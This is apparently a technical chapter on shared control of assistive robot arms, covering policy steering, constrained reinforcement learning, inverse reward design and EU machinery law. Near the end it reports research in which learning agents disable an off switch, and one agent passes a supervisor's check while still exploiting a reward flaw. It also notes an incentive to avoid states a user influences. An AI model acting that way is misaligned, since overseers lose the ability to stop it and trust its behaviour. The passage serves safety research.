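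Partial replacement also produces combinations that no run contained. If the arm senses the weight of the cup, the policy would receive readings of a level wrist and a cup that gets steadily lighter, which would be very odd on an ordinary delivery. So the designer has to test the policy on the mixed states too, because a combination of familiar parts may itself be unfamiliar.

Someone therefore has to decide which coordinates are safe to replace. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) describes a system that asks the user which concepts are irrelevant to the task. It does this using altered demonstrations, which it generates by changing one concept in a scene at a time, such as an object's colour. Sally could easily answer that the wrist angle shouldn't affect where the arm travels, but she would find it harder to judge whether the distance to a hand matters if she hasn't noticed the hand.

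*ASPECT* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite a description of the scene so that a trained agent can reuse a skill it already has. The model is told to make minimal changes and can substitute one object for another if both allow the same action, such as picking up. But a mug of scalding tea and a mug of cold water can both be picked up, so the model could replace the tea with the water and leave out the temperature, which matters if the mug tips.

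### Steering a policy's samples

Another family of methods gives the policy the true observation and influences which of its possible actions it takes. These methods need a *generative policy*, which learns a distribution of trajectories from human demonstrations and samples from it. *Steering Robots with Inference-Time Interactions* (Wang, 2025) describes such policies as a fixed repertoire of skills from which users can choose without retraining.

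*Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) compares several ways of doing this, mostly with *diffusion policies*. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a trajectory like the demonstrated ones remains. The user's input z can be a point in a camera image, a sketched path or a physical push. A function ξ(τ, z) measures how far a trajectory τ is from that input. For a sketch, it adds up the distances between matching points.

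The simplest method draws a batch of trajectories and picks the one with the lowest ξ, which only works if the batch contains what the user wants. *Guided diffusion* instead pulls the trajectory towards the user's input at each denoising step. The trouble is that this behaves roughly like sampling from the sum of the policy's distribution and the user's preference, and a trajectory can score well on a sum while being nearly impossible under the policy. *Stochastic sampling* repeats the denoising several times at each noise level, which brings the result closer to the product

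p(τ) · e^(−ξ(τ, z)),

where p(τ) is the policy's own probability for the trajectory.

If a user's sketch cuts through a wall, a path through the wall might score 0.001 under the policy and 1.0 under the user's preference, while a path round it scores 0.3 and 0.6. Adding the scores favours the path through the wall, 1.001 to 0.9, but multiplying them favours the path round it, 0.18 to 0.001.

The maze experiments support this. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on four million steps of collision-free navigation, then steered it with sketches that might cross walls. Without steering, 1% of its trajectories collided, and the closest trajectory in each batch was on average 0.27 from the sketch. Guided diffusion reduced that distance to 0.11 but raised collisions to 6%. Stochastic sampling reduced it to 0.10 and kept collisions at 1%.

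The next experiment used a real arm in a toy kitchen, with demonstrations of putting a bowl in the microwave or the sink. A user watched the arm begin one skill and tried to switch it to another by clicking on the camera image or pushing the gripper.

| Method | Switched to the user's choice | Executed successfully | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Guided diffusion, by click | 37% | 82% | 32% |
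| Stochastic sampling, by click | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Physical push | 89% | 37% | 30% |

The push is the closest thing here to Sally's hand on the wrist. It was the most reliable way to get the arm to attempt what the user wanted, but in 59% of trials the arm attempted it and failed. Pushing moves the robot itself, so the policy has to continue from wherever the robot ends up, whereas a click changes only what the robot does next.

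A separate test with simulated blocks suggests a compromise: applying the user's guidance only in the earlier denoising steps. With guidance at every step, the arm chose the intended block 86% of the time but picked and placed successfully only 15% of the time. When Wang and colleagues turned the guidance off for the later steps, the arm chose the intended block 83% of the time and picked and placed successfully 84% of the time. The user's input set the rough shape of the movement, and the policy filled in details that it could carry out.

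*To the Noise and Back* (2023) used partial diffusion to move a user's action towards demonstrated ones, which leaves the user with less control the more closely the action conforms to the demonstrations. *RoboPrompt* (2026) turns sparse human input into a draft action and refines it with the policy. An adjustable starting step sets how much the policy influences the draft.

These methods would not water Sally's flowers if her policy had learned only from level deliveries. A pour has almost no probability under such a policy, so the product is tiny however strongly she asks, and the sampler would return something close to an ordinary delivery. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) identifies the underlying assumption that the policy can already generate viable actions but selects badly among them. Some methods also actively avoid unfamiliar situations. *PPGuide* (2026) describes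 one, Latent Policy Barrier, that predicts upcoming out-of-distribution observations and steers the policy away from them. This would keep Sally from getting the pour she asked for, even if the arm moved smoothly.

The child's hand is safer here than under IODA because the policy still receives the real scene, but only if the policy learned to react to hands. If the demonstrations contained no people, a trajectory that is highly probable under them can still pass through someone's fingers. Wang and colleagues counted collisions and failed executions, which are closer to harm than misplaced beads, but they left a study with users for future work. They also list the computation needed for sampling as a limitation, which matters when a person is waiting for the arm to respond.

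### Bringing the robot back by hand

So far the user's push has caused the problems, but it can also solve them. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large pre-trained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. VLAs often fail when objects aren't where they were in training. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets a person nudge the arm by joystick until it reaches a state from which the VLA can carry on alone.

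Their method is a form of blending, with α as the robot's share of the command. With the joystick at rest, α is 1. When the user moves it, the researchers tried three rules. *Takeover* sets α to 0 and *equal blending* sets it to 0.5. The third rule depends on the angle θ between the two commands,

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)).

When the user and the policy push the same way, α is 0.998 and the policy keeps control, but α drops to 0.002 when they push in opposite directions, which gives the user almost all the control. Separate rules for the gripper keep the policy from immediately undoing the user's decision to open or close it.

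Fourteen people tried this in simulation and thirteen on a real Franka arm, where they stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup while watching through a webcam. On the real arm, the VLA alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts and people working by remote control alone in 34.5%. Equal blending reached 64.3%, the angle rule 67.2% and takeover 77.4%, with people at the controls for less than half the time. Average scores on a standard workload questionnaire were 28% lower than with remote control. These comparisons with remote control used paired tests corrected for multiple comparisons, so they have stronger statistical support than the flower study. Attempts on the real arm ended as soon as an object fell over, which modestly penalised clumsiness.

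Equal blending did much worse in simulation, where its success rate was 44%, the same as remote control. It didn't reduce the workload there either, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the task, since it probably required long movements directly against the policy. At α = 0.5, equal and opposite commands cancel out, so the arm doesn't move.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the angle rule with inference-time policy steering, using a diffusion policy on 11 simulated subtasks. The policy alone averaged 45%, inference-time steering 66% and the angle rule 93%. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it used ten attempts per subtask and a single operator, who had experience of robot arms. It also isn't quite like for like, because someone who can correct the arm at every moment contributes far more than someone who supplies a steering objective.

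The volunteers and the VLA had the same goal, such as stacking a cup or freeing a pen. Sally's goal differs from her arm's, so the angle rule would serve her badly. Suppose each command has only two numbers, travel and wrist roll, and Sally commands (0, 1). If the policy commands only travel, (1, 0), the cosine is 0 and α is 0.5. The arm travels and the wrist turns at half speed, which is tolerable. But if the policy also commands the wrist to level the cup, its command is (1, −1), the cosine is −0.71 and α falls to 0.014. Travel drops to 1.4% of its normal speed, so practically all the water lands on one flower while she turns the wrist. Takeover would stop the travel altogether, leaving her to carry the cup herself. Strict partition avoids this because a conflict over the wrist doesn't affect the other motors.

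The blend also doesn't check where the user is pushing. If the child's hand is in the camera images, the policy has that information, but a user who has taken over can still drive the robot straight into the hand. Zhou and colleagues note that their method uses no contact or safety estimates and can fail when the policy is confident but wrong.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) deals more directly with tasks outside everything the policy knows, by having the robot build and correct a library of skills during use. In a user study with SAPS as one of the baselines, SAPS succeeded on about 67% of attempts at out-of-distribution tasks, while the new method reached 100% after three interactions. On the first attempt, the library was empty and the user had to control the robot through the entire task. Sally would have to water her flowers once using the joystick before the arm could help.

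## How should rewards and constraints cover states only a user would reach?

Designers can also prepare the arm for a tipped cup by changing how they write its reward and constraints. They usually express a safety requirement in one of four ways: penalizing violations in the reward, limiting the expected number of violations, setting a limit for every state, or ending the training episode when a violation occurs. A robot that works alone may behave identically under all four, but they have different consequences once a user has steered it into a violation.

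### A price for each violation

Let c(s, a) be the cost of a violation, for instance 1 for every time step in which the cup spills and 0 otherwise. A *penalty* subtracts this cost from the reward,

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − p · c(s, a),

where the weight p sets how much a violation matters. Choosing p is hard even without a user. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, point out that low collision penalties can lead to reckless movement and high ones can discourage exploration. Testing a new weight also means training a new policy. And as the forbidden-zone example showed, two weights that produce the same solo behaviour can produce opposite behaviour once a user has put the robot in the zone.

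A penalty also influences the policy only if the policy's actions can change it. While Sally holds the cup tipped, the arm incurs p at every step, whatever it does. If p is 5 and the reward already deducts 1 per step until arrival, the arm now loses 6 per step. If the arm trained with her hand on its wrist and its reward doesn't penalize speed, its best response to a penalty meant to discourage spills would be to hurry to the target while spilling.

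### A budget for violations

The *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the cost separate from the reward. The policy must

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected total reward, J_C(π) is the expected total cost and d is a budget. Designers can give d a physical meaning, which is easier than finding the right weight for a penalty.

A common way to solve this problem is to form the *Lagrangian*,

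L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d).

Training improves the policy for the current λ, raises λ while the policy is over budget, and lowers it towards 0 when the policy is under budget. For any fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the policy is trained to maximise J(π) − λJ_C(π). This is the same objective as with the penalty, except that an algorithm chooses the weight λ.

The algorithm stops raising the weight λ once the robot meets the budget during training. In the forbidden-zone example, with a small budget for steps in the zone, λ would settle near 2/3, the point at which a robot acting on its own starts to prefer the detour. At that weight, a robot that a user has put in the zone continues through it.

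Similarly, a policy can meet the budget on its own but exceed it when a user steers the robot. Suppose d is 0.01 violations per episode. Without a user, the policy enters a dangerous zone in 1 of 100 episodes and always commits one violation there. Its expected cost is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, which meets the budget exactly. If a user takes the robot into the zone in half of all episodes, the expected cost rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, fifty times the budget, although the policy hasn't changed.

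In general, if the robot enters the zone at most once per episode,

J_C = q · v,

where q is the probability of entering and v is the expected number of violations after entering. The budget limits only the product. Training can meet it by making q small and leaving v at 1, and a robot that seldom enters the zone gets little practice at behaving well there. But in shared control the user has a large say in q. To stay within budget with this user, the robot would need v = 0.02, or one violation in every 50 visits.

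Designers should therefore measure v separately, by starting test episodes inside the zone. Since q can't exceed 1, a policy with v ≤ d stays within budget no matter how often the user enters the zone. But v also depends on what the user does inside it, so the tests need a user who keeps steering the robot.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider budgets natural for costs that add up over time, such as fuel or total exposure, but less so for limits that apply at each moment, such as joint torque. Budgets are also a poor fit for collisions between a robot arm and people, because a week without contact doesn't make a later collision acceptable.

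### A limit in every state

A per-state constraint removes the average:

c(s, π(s)) ≤ 0 for every state s.

Hard safety requires a constraint to hold in every state, however often the user visits it. Milosevic and colleagues call this a stronger guarantee than their own training method offers. The constraint has to cover the states a user can reach, as well as those the policy visits on its own.

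The formula also gives no guidance once the robot has broken the limit. If the limit on tilt is 30 degrees and Sally holds the cup at 70, every command available to the arm violates it. A designer could require the violation to shrink instead, for example by demanding

c(s′) ≤ 0.9 · c(s) whenever c(s) > 0,

where c(s) is the number of degrees above the limit. An excess of 40 degrees would then have to fall to 36 or less at the next step. The arm can't do this either while Sally has the wrist. A useful constraint has to concern something the policy still controls, such as what lies beneath the cup while it is tipped.

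In practice, much constrained training allows a small probability of violation. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that policies choose actions partly at random while they learn, which makes a probability of zero hard to achieve, so they set the limit for most undesirable events at 0.025. Strict enforcement usually comes from a safety filter at run time, which *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) treats as a complement to safety terms in training.

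### Ending the episode

Many engineers stop a training episode when the robot does something forbidden, such as falling over, so the robot loses all the reward it could still have earned.

This deters the robot only if continuing would earn it positive total reward. Suppose Sally's arm loses 1 point per step and gains 50 on arrival. From 60 steps away, delivering the cup scores −60 + 50 = −10, while spilling at once ends the episode at about −1, so the arm would learn to spill on purpose. Adding 1 to the reward at every step fixes this example, because a delivery then scores 50 from any distance. In general, a robot never gains by ending an episode early if no later reward can be negative.

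Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in their version of termination, adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to adding a bonus for the probability of surviving without termination. Adding such a constant may therefore change how cautious the robot is. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that earlier robot work with terminations had not examined how they interact with reward design.

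Termination has a more serious drawback for shared control, because it leaves the policy untrained for whatever comes after a violation. If every episode ends at the first spill, the arm never learns what to do with a tipped cup. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, address this with *stochastic terminations*. Their policy maximises

E[ Σₜ ( Πₖ₌₀..ₜ γ(1 − δₖ) ) · rₜ ],

where γ discounts later rewards and δₖ is the probability of termination at step k. For each constraint i, the algorithm computes

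δᵢ = pᵢ · min(1, violationᵢ / largest recent violationᵢ),

and the largest δᵢ becomes δ. The number pᵢ is the highest termination probability for that constraint. The simulated robot doesn't actually stop. The algorithm only scales down the rewards from that step onwards, so the robot can still collect experience beyond the limit.

Suppose a robot inside a forbidden zone earns 1 point per step for ten steps, without discounting. Under strict termination, δ is 1 at every step in the zone, so staying and leaving both score 0 and training favors neither. With δ = 0.25 in the zone, staying for all ten steps scores 2.83. Leaving after three steps scores 4.69 because the later rewards stop shrinking, so the policy learns to leave.

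The deterrent fades as violations accumulate. In the experiments by Milosevic and colleagues, the probability of continuing after each step is e^(−λc), where c is the step's cost and λ scales it. If both are 1, five violating steps reduce the weight on later rewards to 0.7%. They also prove that this measure of survival can stay fixed while the total cost grows without limit. The measure therefore doesn't cap how long a robot remains in violation, which is a concern when a user is holding it there.

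### Legged robots that follow commands

The best evidence on these formulations comes from walking robots that work by command following.

Kim and colleagues trained six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot in simulation, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. They used three reward terms and 11 constraints, and had to adjust only one reward coefficient from robot to robot. Every robot met its constraints. The robot still met them when the researchers doubled the weight on saving torque or on smooth motion. With penalties instead of constraints, such a change would alter how much every violation counts relative to the reward. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking with the real robot Raibo, the measured constraint values were 0.007 for joint angles, 0.001 for joint speeds and 0.002 for torques, all well below 0.025.

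The behavior those figures permit depends on the constraint. A limit of 0.025 on contact between the robot's body and its surroundings would allow 37.5 seconds of contact in 25 minutes. That much contact is tolerable when a knee brushes a step, but not when the knee presses on somebody's hand.

The average also covers all the commands used in training. Suppose a robot breaks a limit in 10% of time steps when the user requests a speed in the fastest tenth of the range, and in 1% otherwise. If training draws commands evenly from the range, the average is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%, which is below the allowed 2.5%. But a user who always requests speeds in the fastest tenth gets a rate of 10%, four times what is allowed.

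Newer work still draws commands at random. In *LOCU* (2026), the robots Cassie and Laikago practise forward speeds and turning rates drawn uniformly from fixed ranges. Limits on balance and height are strict, while the limit on foot timing is looser because it mainly regularises the gait. The commanded sideways speed is always 0 in training, so neither the commands nor the limits constrain what happens when a user requests a sideways step.

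Chane-Sane and colleagues tested their terminations on Solo-12, a small four-legged robot. On flat ground in simulation, the robot earned a reward of 0 with strict termination. The researchers suspect that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never gets feedback. With stochastic termination, the robot earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. With a rival method that uses separate cost estimates, it earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time.

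The researchers then sent the real robot over stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. They tested four trained policies per version, and each policy attempted each obstacle ten times.

| Version | Successful crossings | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Style constraints always on | 34.4% | 3.7% |
| Style constraints on flat ground only, speed command as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
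| Style constraints on flat ground only, speed command as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |

One of the style constraints keeps the body level, which is sensible on flat ground but gets in the way on stairs. When the researchers applied the style constraints everywhere, the robot crossed fewer obstacles and broke its torque limit more often. A constraint that doesn't suit the situation can therefore make a robot less safe. Sally's rule against spilling is similarly unsuited to a flower bed.

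The last two rows differ in how strongly training enforces the requested speed. When speed was a reward, the robot often would not take the stairs sideways and succeeded in 42.5% of attempts. When speed was a constraint, it succeeded in 85%, but the share of time it spent over the torque limit on those stairs rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. Making command-following a constraint puts it in competition with the constraints that protect the robot, so designers should be wary of letting it compete with constraints that protect people.

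Other recent systems reserve constraints for physical limits. *LoComposition* (2026) uses them for operating limits and leaves the style of walking to an energy term in the reward. Termination needs a reward that never falls below 0, and the exponential velocity reward in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) meets that requirement. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends stochastic termination to a legged robot with an arm, and describes it as a special case of constrained learning that suffices for most robot control. These experiments mostly concern damage to the robot and the quality of its gait. They don't show that the same training would protect a person if a user pushed the robot towards them.

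### Treating the written reward as evidence

A policy trained by any of these methods is optimized for the designer's numbers as written, even in situations the designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers choose a reward with certain scenes in mind and check that it works there, so it is good evidence for those scenes but poor evidence for others.

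In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets that it might meet lava. A robot that optimises her reward literally will drive through lava if that route is shorter.

Let φ(ξ) count the features of a path ξ, such as its cells of dirt, grass and lava. A list of weights w gives the path a reward of w·φ(ξ). Alice writes the weights w̃, but her true preferences are w*. The method assumes that she probably chose weights that work well in the training environment M̃:

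P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average feature count when the robot follows w̃ in M̃, and β expresses how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that w is what she wanted:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava count is 0 for every reward Alice could have written. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and the robot's belief about lava doesn't change. This is true even if Alice explicitly wrote a 0 for lava, since her tests couldn't have revealed the mistake.

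The robot then draws possible weights wᵢ from this distribution and plans for the worst one in each state:

ξ* = argmax Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ).

If the sampled lava weights range from −5 to +5, it counts every lava cell as −5 and goes round.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no label for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each cell. All methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each cell into a known terrain type, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

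In shared control, the user may already have steered the robot onto the lava. What the robot does next then depends on the reference point against which the planner measures rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered several reference points, including the robot's starting state and its average experience in training. Suppose dirt has a weight of 0.1 and lava's weight could be anything from −5 to 5.

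- If the reference is the starting state, staying on the lava scores 0 under every possible weight. Moving to dirt scores 0.1 minus the lava weight, which is −4.9 in the worst case, so the robot stays on the lava.
- If the reference is training experience, here roughly a dirt cell, dirt scores 0. Lava scores −5.1 in the worst case, so the robot leaves.

Both robots are cautious, but one effectively stops while the other returns to familiar states. The training reference also did best in the researchers' own comparison.

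To use the method, engineers would have to store the reward with a record of the environments the designer had in mind. The method also assumes that those environments shaped the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead models the written reward as independent of the environment, given the true reward. Under that model, the written reward carries no information about where the robot should distrust it.

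Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything its designer didn't consider is less useful, because it will avoid good things as well as bad ones. Their example is a giant pot of gold. Sally's pour is also a good thing that such a robot would avoid. As with the penalty for the forbidden zone, the arm's spill-free runs don't show how bad a spill is, so a worst-case planner may treat a spill as terrible and refuse to pour.

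The researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. In Sally's case, the designer may be the wrong person to ask, because only Sally knows that the water is meant for the flowers. The robot also needs a way to represent the answer, because if its state doesn't include what is under the cup, no set of weights can distinguish a flower bed from a laptop.

### Foreseeable misuse in product law

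Designers can't anticipate every use of a machine, but European product law expects them to consider more than the intended use. Recital 5 of the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, refers to risks from the intended use "or any reasonably foreseeable misuse" of a machine (Council of the European Union, 2023). The Regulation starts to apply and replaces the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document.

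"Misuse" doesn't imply bad intentions. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021) reproduces the definitions in the Commission's proposal, which equate intended use with following the instructions and misuse with use that the instructions didn't intend. The Directive adds that foreseeable misuse results from readily predictable human behaviour, and a manufacturer's risk assessment must already cover it. If a company sells a cup-carrying arm and lets the user turn the wrist, it can predict that somebody will tip a cup. If the manual warned against pouring, Sally's plan would be misuse, but the company would still have to consider it.

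The duty covers risks to health and safety, and in some cases to animals, property or the environment. It doesn't require the company to make pouring work, so an arm that always refused to pour might satisfy the law and still be useless to Sally.

According to a summary by the European Parliament, the Commission also considers past harm from foreseeable misuse when it decides which kinds of machine belong in the special risk categories of the EU's Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a machine with safety-relevant AI, such as a vision system that detects people, could fall under both the Regulation and the EU's AI Act. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 addresses that overlap.

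Robot standards give more specific guidance. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, which are more like Sally's arm. Both build on a general risk assessment method that includes foreseeable misuse.

### A new specification for the cup robot

A better specification for Sally's arm would reward only progress towards the target and turn the other reward terms into constraints. It would also state who may lift each constraint and what the arm does after a violation.

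| Constraint | May the user lift it? | After a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force stays below a fixed limit | No | Back away from the contact |
| Speed falls as the arm nears a person | No | Slow to the limit, or stop |
| No hot liquid tips over a person | No | Move the cup clear and level it |
| No spilling | Yes, in a chosen place | Level the cup; if lifted, continue |

The speed rule might allow up to 0.5 metres per second when the nearest person is at least 50 cm away, with the limit falling evenly to 0 at 10 cm. At 30 cm, the arm could move at up to 0.25 metres per second. These numbers are illustrative, and real ones would have to come from a risk assessment. The arm also needs a sensor to measure its distance from people.

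No user may lift the constraints that protect other people, since Sally can't accept a risk on behalf of a bystander. She may still want stricter limits. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, let people set their own limits for an arm that served coffee. People moved their arms around the stationary robot to demonstrate distances that felt nearly dangerous, and the demonstrations also determined how far the cup could tilt. A designer could combine both sources with

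minimum distance = max(user's distance, designer's distance),

so that a nervous user can increase the gap but a careless one can't shrink it below the designer's value.

The spilling rule can include a switch, m, which is 0 by default and 1 when Sally has permitted pouring:

(1 − m) · spill(s) ≤ 0.

With m = 1, the left side is always 0, so the constraint has no effect. The permission should apply only above the flower bed and expire when the cup leaves it. Otherwise the arm might pour Sally's next cup of tea over the carpet.

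The policy must receive m as an input and be trained with both values. If it has only learned to avoid spills, it will keep avoiding them after the constraint is switched off. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) describes a humanoid robot with a comparable switch. The robot accepts forward speeds up to 1 metre per second in normal mode and up to 3 in fast mode, which the operator has to request explicitly. The policy can follow commands across the whole range. Designers can also keep adjustable rules outside the learned policy, as in *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025), where constraints can differ between training and deployment.

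The responses in the last column of the table matter as much as the limits. For example, an arm that stops while pressing on a trapped hand keeps pressing. A robot holding hot tea above somebody's lap should move clear, provided its path doesn't pass over another person. It has to wait until Sally releases the wrist before levelling the cup.

The arm also has to practise these responses starting from states beyond the limits. The humanoid's training includes fallen states, and the real robot got up from lying face down and face up without a separate recovery program. Sally's arm would need training episodes that begin with a tipped cup or a hand against the gripper.

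## How should a policy be trained if a person will change its actions?

If some training episodes begin with a tipped cup, Sally's robot arm can learn to recover from a state she might create. But it will learn that she may keep holding its wrist afterwards only if something simulates her actions during training.

### The user as part of the environment

To the policy, Sally's hand works like a gust of wind, because both change what happens after a command. Let h(u | s) be the probability that the user gives input u in state s. Averaging over her inputs gives the transition probabilities that the policy faces:

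P_h(s′ | s, r) = Σᵤ h(u | s) · P(s′ | s, (u, r)).

Suppose that at some point on the route Sally tilts the cup in 30% of steps. The command "travel 1 cm" then has a 30% chance of leading to a tilted cup. A user with different habits gives the arm a different transition function, so the best policy may be different too.

Engineers choose h when they decide who or what supplies the user's input in training. An arm that trains alone has no h, since the policy turns the wrist itself. *Simulated users* are programs that imitate people, and training maximises the average score over them. *Random commands* replace the imitation with noise. An *adversarial user* is a program that looks for the inputs that hurt the score most, so the policy has to maximise

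min over h of J(π, h),

where J(π, h) is the expected total reward of policy π with user h.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A robot arm delivers cups past a seated person, and the user sometimes pushes the arm towards that person. The near route takes 10 steps and the wide route takes 16. The penalty is equivalent to 40 steps for failing to deliver and 100 steps for a collision. A push always causes a collision on the near route, but only 30% of the time on the wide one. The table gives the expected total penalty for each choice, measured in steps, with the lowest in bold.

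| Training partner | Chance of a push | Near route | Wide route | No delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | **10** | 16 | 40 |
| Simulated users | 2% | **12** | 16.6 | 40 |
| Random commands | 25% | 35 | **23.5** | 40 |
| Adversarial user | 100% | 110 | 46 | **40** |

When the arm is trained with simulated users, they push it so seldom that it still takes the near route, and it collides in 2% of deliveries. Training with random commands makes the arm more cautious, which adds 6 steps to each delivery for a user who never pushes it. When the arm is trained against the adversary, it doesn't deliver anything.

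In return, adversarial training can bound the cost. If the cost is at most 40 with the worst user in the set, it is at most 40 with all the others, provided that training found the worst one. Designers can also limit the adversary. If it is allowed to push in only half of all deliveries, the wide route is best again, with a cost of 31 compared with 40.

Training with random commands can miss states that a person would reach deliberately. If the wrist turns one degree up or down at random at each step, it is typically about 10 degrees from level after 100 steps. Sally reaches 70 degrees in 70 steps by turning it the same way each time, which random turns will practically never do. Noise that persists over many steps is closer to a person's deliberate input. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) disturbs its simulated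 user in phases that build up and fade gradually.

### When the robot executes something else

The choice of learning algorithm matters as well, because some algorithms ignore the user even when she is present throughout training. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* analyses this with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. It adds one function to an ordinary MDP,

P_A(a | π, s),

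the probability that the robot executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without interference, this is just π(a | s). The paper calls π the *virtual policy*. The *executed policy* is what the robot actually does, and it can depend on the whole of π, for instance when a supervisor inspects the policy before letting it act.

Partitioned control fits this description if the policy still issues wrist commands that never reach the motor. Then

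P_A((u, r) | π, s) = h(u | s) · π(r | s),

where π(r | s) is the probability that the policy chooses r, whatever wrist command it adds.

Many algorithms learn an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards

R(s, a) + γ · Q(s′, a′),

with γ as the discount. They differ in which next action a′ they put into this formula.

| Method | Next action a′ in the estimate | Does the policy account for modifications? |
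|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the virtual policy | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | One drawn from the executed policy | Yes, but only in later steps |
| Evolution strategies | None: they compare the total rewards of whole policies | Yes |

P_A does not appear in the equations for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, so their solution is the policy that would be best if no one modified the actions. Empirical Sarsa correctly estimates what will follow under the executed policy, but it chooses the current action as if that action were certain to be executed. Its equations may also have no solution. Evolution strategies, which use trial and error over complete policies, find the policy that earns the most reward with the modifications in place.

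Virtual Sarsa ignores modifications even though it is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns about the policy it is currently following. This contradicts an earlier explanation, which held that on-policy methods adapt to modifications and *off-policy* methods ignore them.

The researchers tested the methods in two small grid worlds, training each method 15 times. In one world, a supervisor may interrupt the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes many later actions random. A designer would want the agent to leave both the switch and the whisky alone. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but took the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. No method got both right, because each either accounts for changes to its actions in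 both worlds or ignores them in both.

In a third environment, a supervisor checked the agent's policy in a simulation and overruled the agent if it exploited a flaw in the reward. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by learning a policy that passed the check but still exploited the flaw. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned less, but the researchers considered them arguably preferable because the supervisor could see the flaw in their behaviour.

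*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) notes that ignoring how others override one's decisions is generally suboptimal. Designers accept this drawback if they want an agent not to resist a stop button. Kenton and colleagues also doubt that the earlier paper's incentive diagrams are reliable, since one diagram can fit systems with different incentives. The results in the table don't need the diagrams because they follow from the equations.

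An installed policy no longer learns, so Sally's robot arm will keep the responses it learned with its training partners, even if she behaves quite differently from them.

### Ignoring the user or avoiding her

In partitioned control, a learner that ignores the user evaluates its actions as if it controlled every later action. Suppose an arm can carry water over a laptop in 10 steps or around it in 14, with a penalty of 1 per step and 100 for a spill on the laptop. The user tips the wrist in one crossing out of ten. The expected penalty for crossing is 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20, so the arm should go around. A Q-learner whose actions include the wrist crosses, because it calculates a penalty of 10, as if it could always hold the cup level above the laptop.

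The convergence proofs also require the robot to try every action in every state repeatedly. If a user always tips the wrist at the same place, the arm never tries a level cup there, and its estimate for that action may be little more than a guess. The proofs cover only methods that store a separate number for each state and action, so they don't show what large neural networks do. SAC, the algorithm behind Sally's arm, uses next actions drawn from its own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does. It would probably ignore her in the same way if its training records contained the executed wrist commands.

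Under strict partition, a simple fix is to remove the wrist from the policy's actions. The policy then chooses only r, Sally's input becomes part of P_h, and even Q-learning accounts for that input.

But an arm that accounts for Sally may learn to carry cups well while keeping away from the places where she wants to pour. If the laptop is replaced by a flower bed and the penalty for spilling stays the same, the calculation is the same, and the arm learns to go round the flowers. More generally, if a user's input tends to lower the reward, a learner that adapts to the user has an incentive to avoid states in which the user has influence.

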